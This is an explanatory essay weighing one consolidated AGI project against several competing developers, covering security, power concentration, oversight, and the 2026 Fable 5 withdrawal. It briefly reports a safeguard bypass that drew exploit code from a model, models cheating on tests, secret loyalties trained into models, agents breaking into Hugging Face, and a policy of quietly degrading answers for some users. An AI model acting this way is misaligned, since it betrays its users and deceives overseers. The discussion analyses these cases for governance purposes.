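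Suppose each of five developers has a 10% chance of losing its weights each year. If the risks are independent, the chance that at least one developer loses them is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. A single project would be safer unless its own risk exceeded 41%. But the risks probably aren't independent, because developers use much of the same software and hardware, and one method of attack could work on several of them. If the risks were perfectly linked, the combined chance would be only 10%, and merging the developers into one project with the same 10% risk would bring no benefit.

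Forethought thinks a single project would do more to keep model weights from criminals and small states than from China, which has the skill to attack one project or several and would have more reason to attack a single one. Hadshar and Davidson expect that the government could provide or require strong security at several developers. Critics reply that several developers are only as secure as the weakest of them, and that more people would be able to leak.

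Other critics think projects should be compared when they reach the same capability, even if they reach it on different dates. If a merger sped up progress, the single project would reach a dangerous capability sooner and have less time to build its defences.

### Power over everyone else

Hadshar and Davidson worry most about concentration of power. A single project would have more resources than any one of several competing developers, and fewer outsiders would have the skill and motive to expose its wrongdoing. It could also keep its best systems to itself, because no competitor would force it to sell them widely and cheaply. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published in November 2026, also says that commercial competition "helps prevent a concentration of power", though OpenAI has an obvious interest in remaining a competitor.

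The US government makes the problem worse because it will probably work closely with whoever builds AGI, and the president and other officials can give more attention to one project than to five. The project and the government could come to act as a single centre of power. At worst, a small group could use the project's AI to seize permanent control of the country. Forethought describes how this could happen unnoticed if someone trained models to have secret loyalties to one person or group. Rival developers would have experts able to spot such loyalties.

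A government could write limits into a single project's design, such as a ban on political lobbying. But the project would sell its systems only because a rule required it to, and whoever controlled the project might be able to change that rule. Competing developers sell theirs because they would otherwise lose business.

Hadshar and Davidson find it very unclear whether one project would be better, and their best guess is that it would probably be worse. They put the chance of a catastrophe from AI escaping human control below 10%, lower than many people who study the question do. Someone who thinks the chance is closer to 50% should worry less about which people hold power, since concentrated human power matters only if people stay in control. But to favor a single project, that person would still need to believe it makes such a catastrophe less likely, which depends on what China does.

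They also reject the argument that a single project is inevitable. If AGI earns more than twice what it costs to train, the market can support at least two developers, by the same reasoning as the entry calculation for today's market. The government can also get what it needs through defence contracts.

### Whether extra projects add danger

Some people who favour a single project argue that every extra developer adds another chance that someone will build a catastrophic system. Bostrom once compared inventing technologies to drawing balls from an urn that might contain a black one, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. If each project has a 5% chance of drawing a black ball, the chance that at least one of five independent projects draws one is about 23%.

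The argument assumes that one bad system could do irreparable harm even if everyone else's were safe. If safe systems could contain it, having several developers would be an advantage, because nobody else could respond if a single project's system went wrong. Developers that use the same methods are also likely to make the same mistakes, so each additional developer adds less risk than the calculation implies.

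The risk also depends on how many models developers build, so a single project that trained five generations in a row would run the risk five times. It would have time to study each model before training the next, but several developers could get the same time by coordinating their pace.

### Whether one project would be slower

Another reply is that a single project would greatly slow progress, so the pooled computing power matters little. Supporters of this view cite nuclear fusion, where many groups were learning quickly from different reactor designs in the 1960s, and progress slowed after funding concentrated on ever larger machines of one type. Others answer that magnets and electronics were not yet good enough, and that the field may have centralised because fusion was so hard. The Manhattan Project, an apparent counterexample, is weak evidence about merging existing projects because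 hardly anyone in the West was working on an atomic bomb before it.

Reuters' *Anthropic v. OpenAI* (2026) suggests that the generative AI boom might have come later without the two companies' rivalry, so a slowdown after a merger is plausible. People who want more time for safety research could welcome that slowdown. However, bureaucracy slows safety research too, and if Chinese developers kept their pace, the United States would lose the lead that was supposed to give it time to be careful.

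### What a regulator can see

The simplest argument that consolidation helps oversight is that regulators would have fewer developers to inspect and fewer unreleased models to track. A regulator with 60 inspectors could assign 20 to each of three developers, but only two to each of 30.

But a regulator also needs people who understand the models, and most of those people work for the developers. After a dispute with the US government in June 2026, Anthropic promised in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) to give officials earlier access to its models, assign technical staff to work alongside government evaluators, and provide a significant amount of computing power for government tests. These offers are useful, but an agency that borrows staff and computing power from the company it is testing may find it hard to disagree with that company. If there are several developers, the agency can use one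 developer's expertise to question another's claims, which it cannot do if there is only one.

Comparisons between developers have already been informative. Gray Swan's cheating rates varied so widely between models that a regulator who saw only the worst might have concluded that cheating was unavoidable. CAISI could judge that the safeguards on Z.ai's GLM-5.2 were weak because it could compare them with those on comparable American models. Regulators of water companies, which have no direct competitors, use comparisons in the same way. In England and Wales, the competition authority reviews large mergers of water companies partly to protect the regulator's ability to compare companies.

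Developers can also test each other's models. OpenAI and Anthropic did this once in 2025, and in September 2026 they were negotiating a legally binding agreement to do it again, according to *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow* (Rai, 2026). Under the reported terms, each would get access to the other's commercial models and would not keep the data it collected. The agreement would again leave out unreleased models.

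Regulators need at least two independent developers to make a comparison, and with a third they can tell which of the first two is unusual. They would therefore lose little comparative information if a merger left four American developers, but nearly all of it if developers merged into one project.

### The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw its two best models three days after their release. Claude Fable 5, the public version, had the highest score on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, according to AI Safety Newsletter's *AISN #75*. Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, was for selected security partners.

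| Date in 2026 | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases both models |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department requires a licence for any foreign national to use them, and Anthropic cuts off all users |
| 26 June | The government lets a group of American organisations use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | The government lifts the controls |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores access to Fable 5 worldwide |

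The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled the models for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order arrived at 5:21 pm on a Friday and gave no specific details of the security concern.

The concern came from Amazon, which invests in Anthropic, sells its models and builds competing ones. Amazon's researchers had found a way to make Fable 5 identify software flaws that its safeguards should have stopped it from discussing. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Amazon's chief executive Andy Jassy then raised the matter with officials, according to Transformer's *Is Fable the wakeup call DC needed?*, a newsletter article from the following week. The government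 had reportedly tested the model before its release and had not told Anthropic to hold it back.

Anthropic then ran the same tests on other models. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 all found the same flaws, and every model it tried, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit. Anthropic stood to benefit from this result, but anyone with access to the rival models could check it. If the result is right, the order did little to reduce the danger, because people could still get the same help from other models. Without other developers' models for comparison, neither Anthropic nor its critics could easily have shown whether Fable 5 was unusually dangerous.

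The government acted quickly because the law let the Commerce Department act almost alone. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* reports that the order was an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it needs an export licence, issued under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, told Congress in July that such letters don't need formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, according to S&P Global (2026). He denied that a phone call had prompted the decision and said it was based on the government's own evaluation of the risk.

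The government's motives are also uncertain. Earlier in the year the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to let it use Claude for surveillance or autonomous warfare. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) observed that the government now considered Anthropic too dangerous for either itself or foreigners to use. A week after the order, Transformer could not tell whether security, dislike of the company or both had driven it. When a country has only a few suppliers, officials can put heavy pressure on one of them by sending it a letter. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) named the chance that the government could switch off Anthropic's models at will as a risk to the share listing the company was then preparing.

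Kessler extended the threat to other developers. When a congressman asked whether the government could compel the next developer to submit a model for testing, he replied that companies now know the government has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". The executive order of June 2026 calls that testing voluntary, but a developer that declines has reason to expect the government to use those tools.

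Having several developers limited the damage to users, who could switch to GPT-5.5 or older Claude models during the 19 days without Fable 5. If a single project had supplied everyone, the same order would have cut off all frontier AI. Foreign governments seem to have drawn a similar conclusion, since leaders at that month's G7 summit reportedly discussed a "trusted partners" scheme to guarantee their access to advanced models.

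The dispute also produced some governance methods. Anthropic trained a new filter that it said blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases but also refused more harmless requests. With Amazon, Microsoft and Google, it also began drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting around a model's safeguards. The scale would measure how much more a jailbreak lets users do than existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort an attack needs and how easily someone could find the technique. The first measure requires a comparison with other available models, so it would mean much less if there were only one developer.

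### Designs between one project and several

Forethought describes a single project that would be limited to pre-training and safety testing. It would give several private companies access to models close to its best, and those companies would adapt the models and compete to sell them. Only the project could scale up pre-training, so American developers would not race each other to do it. The project would not sell to the public, so it could not easily charge monopoly prices or use its profits to influence politics.

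This design is weak because developers now get much of a model's capability from reinforcement learning after pre-training. OpenAI's agents were at that stage when they broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Companies that adapted the project's models could still race each other through this dangerous stage unless the project also did most of the reinforcement learning, which would restore much of the project's power.

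The reverse arrangement would keep several developers but require a central body's approval before any of them trained a much more capable model. The limits on superintelligence that Altman and Brockman proposed in November are a partial version of this.

A government could also require the leading developer to sell rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective computing power of its best model, to keep it from getting too far ahead. But in Armstrong and colleagues' theoretical model, a leader takes fewer precautions when its lead is smaller, so a rule that prevents a monopoly could make the leader less careful.

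Other designs are international. In October 2026 Altman described three possible outcomes to OpenAI's staff, according to The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI*. The News' *Sam Altman outlines 3 AI endgames, including one company dominating all rivals* summarises them:

- An inspectorate like the International Atomic Energy Agency would enforce safety rules and check developers' claims.
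- The main developers would merge or pool their research in an international body that supplied models to member countries. Altman named this plan after Demis Hassabis, who has proposed a "CERN for AI", after the European physics laboratory.
- One company would build AI that improves itself, become rich enough to shut out everyone else and "melt everyone else's GPUs", the chips that AI runs on.

Altman reportedly favoured the inspectorate and called the third outcome "terrible". The inspectorate would keep several developers, so they could still be compared with one another. The joint project would end the race between them but leave inspectors with only one source of information. OpenAI had already called in June for an international organisation able to slow frontier development when needed, according to Transformer's *A Fable about the future of power*. Neither design would do much about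 the race between the United States and China unless both countries joined.

### OpenAI's promise to stand aside

Developers could also merge their efforts late, when one of them is close to AGI. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival that got close first and to assist it instead. It left the details to case-by-case agreements but gave "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger. Such an arrangement could give the leader the benefits of a merger at the most dangerous moment while allowing competition until then.

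The promise remains in OpenAI's charter, which was on the company's website in late June 2026. Tech Trenches' *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era* found the charter's definition of AGI unchanged in September. But the company's newer statement of principles, *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), omits the promise, as Euronews (2026) pointed out in April. Its commitment is much weaker than a promise to stop, since Altman only expects periods when OpenAI will need to collaborate with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further.

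The trigger has also become harder to apply. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September, Brockman welcomed reporters to the "AGI era" and said he personally thought the company had reached AGI. If OpenAI believes it has already built AGI, it cannot consider any rival close to building it first. OpenAI also decides for itself whether a rival qualifies, and Altman reportedly told staff in October that the company must not lose ground to competitors. The promise therefore looks very unlikely to have any effect.

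After OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, the directors discussed a merger with Anthropic, a rival developer. Drew reports in *An OpenAI Founder Discusses Anthropic Merger Talks, Internal Beefs in Deposition* that Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist and a director, described the talks under legal questioning. He said Anthropic had at first expressed "excitement", but the talks soon collapsed over practical obstacles. Marketing AI Institute adds that the deal would probably have put Dario Amodei in charge. Sutskever also testified that Helen Toner, another director, had suggested the merger, which she publicly disputed.

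The talks began with the crisis over Altman, not a judgement that Anthropic was close to AGI, so they don't seem to have been an attempt to carry out the charter. But they show how suddenly consolidation could happen. A handful of directors considered combining two of the leading developers within days, and the public learned much of what happened only through a lawsuit two years later.

### The case against gatekeepers

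Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software companies Databricks and Perplexity, thinks the industry already relies too much on a few companies' judgement. He accepts in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, written in the summer of 2026, that advanced AI could help people build biological weapons or launch cyberattacks, but he objects that a handful of companies now decide who may work at the frontier and on what. His example is an Anthropic policy that could have quietly made the company's AI give worse answers to users who seemed to be training competing systems. Anthropic dropped the policy after researchers complained, but Konwinski objects that the company thought the decision was its to make.

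He also argues that secrecy makes AI less safe, because medicine and aviation improved when people could openly find and correct mistakes. The comparison only partly supports his argument, since governments approve new drugs and aircraft before anyone can sell them. His other example is the internet, which engineers kept open when telephone and computing companies had reasons to close it. But a network protocol could not help someone make a weapon, so keeping the internet open carried much less risk.

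Konwinski wants a research commons, an institution funded by public and philanthropic money where scientists could work on frontier models without joining a private developer. It would need enormous computing power, and he concedes that it could not match the largest companies' budgets. It could give regulators the independent experts they lack if it mostly studied existing models, but training its own frontier models would make it one more developer, with the same questions about security and release.

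Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan put less weight on who builds the models. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), they expect AI to be transformative and to keep improving quickly, but they think slow adaptation by people and organisations will limit how quickly it has effects. They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, without assuming that this leads to superintelligence. They want institutional reform and call society's resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks.

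Resilience means preparing for harm whoever causes it, for example by repairing software before criminals attack it or by building defences that work against any new pathogen. Such measures would help whether one developer led or several did, and even if someone stole a model's weights. They would do less against a system that nobody could control, the danger that most worries people who want a single project. They also take time, as the slow repair of AI-found software flaws has shown, so defenders would still benefit if developers released dangerous capabilities more slowly.
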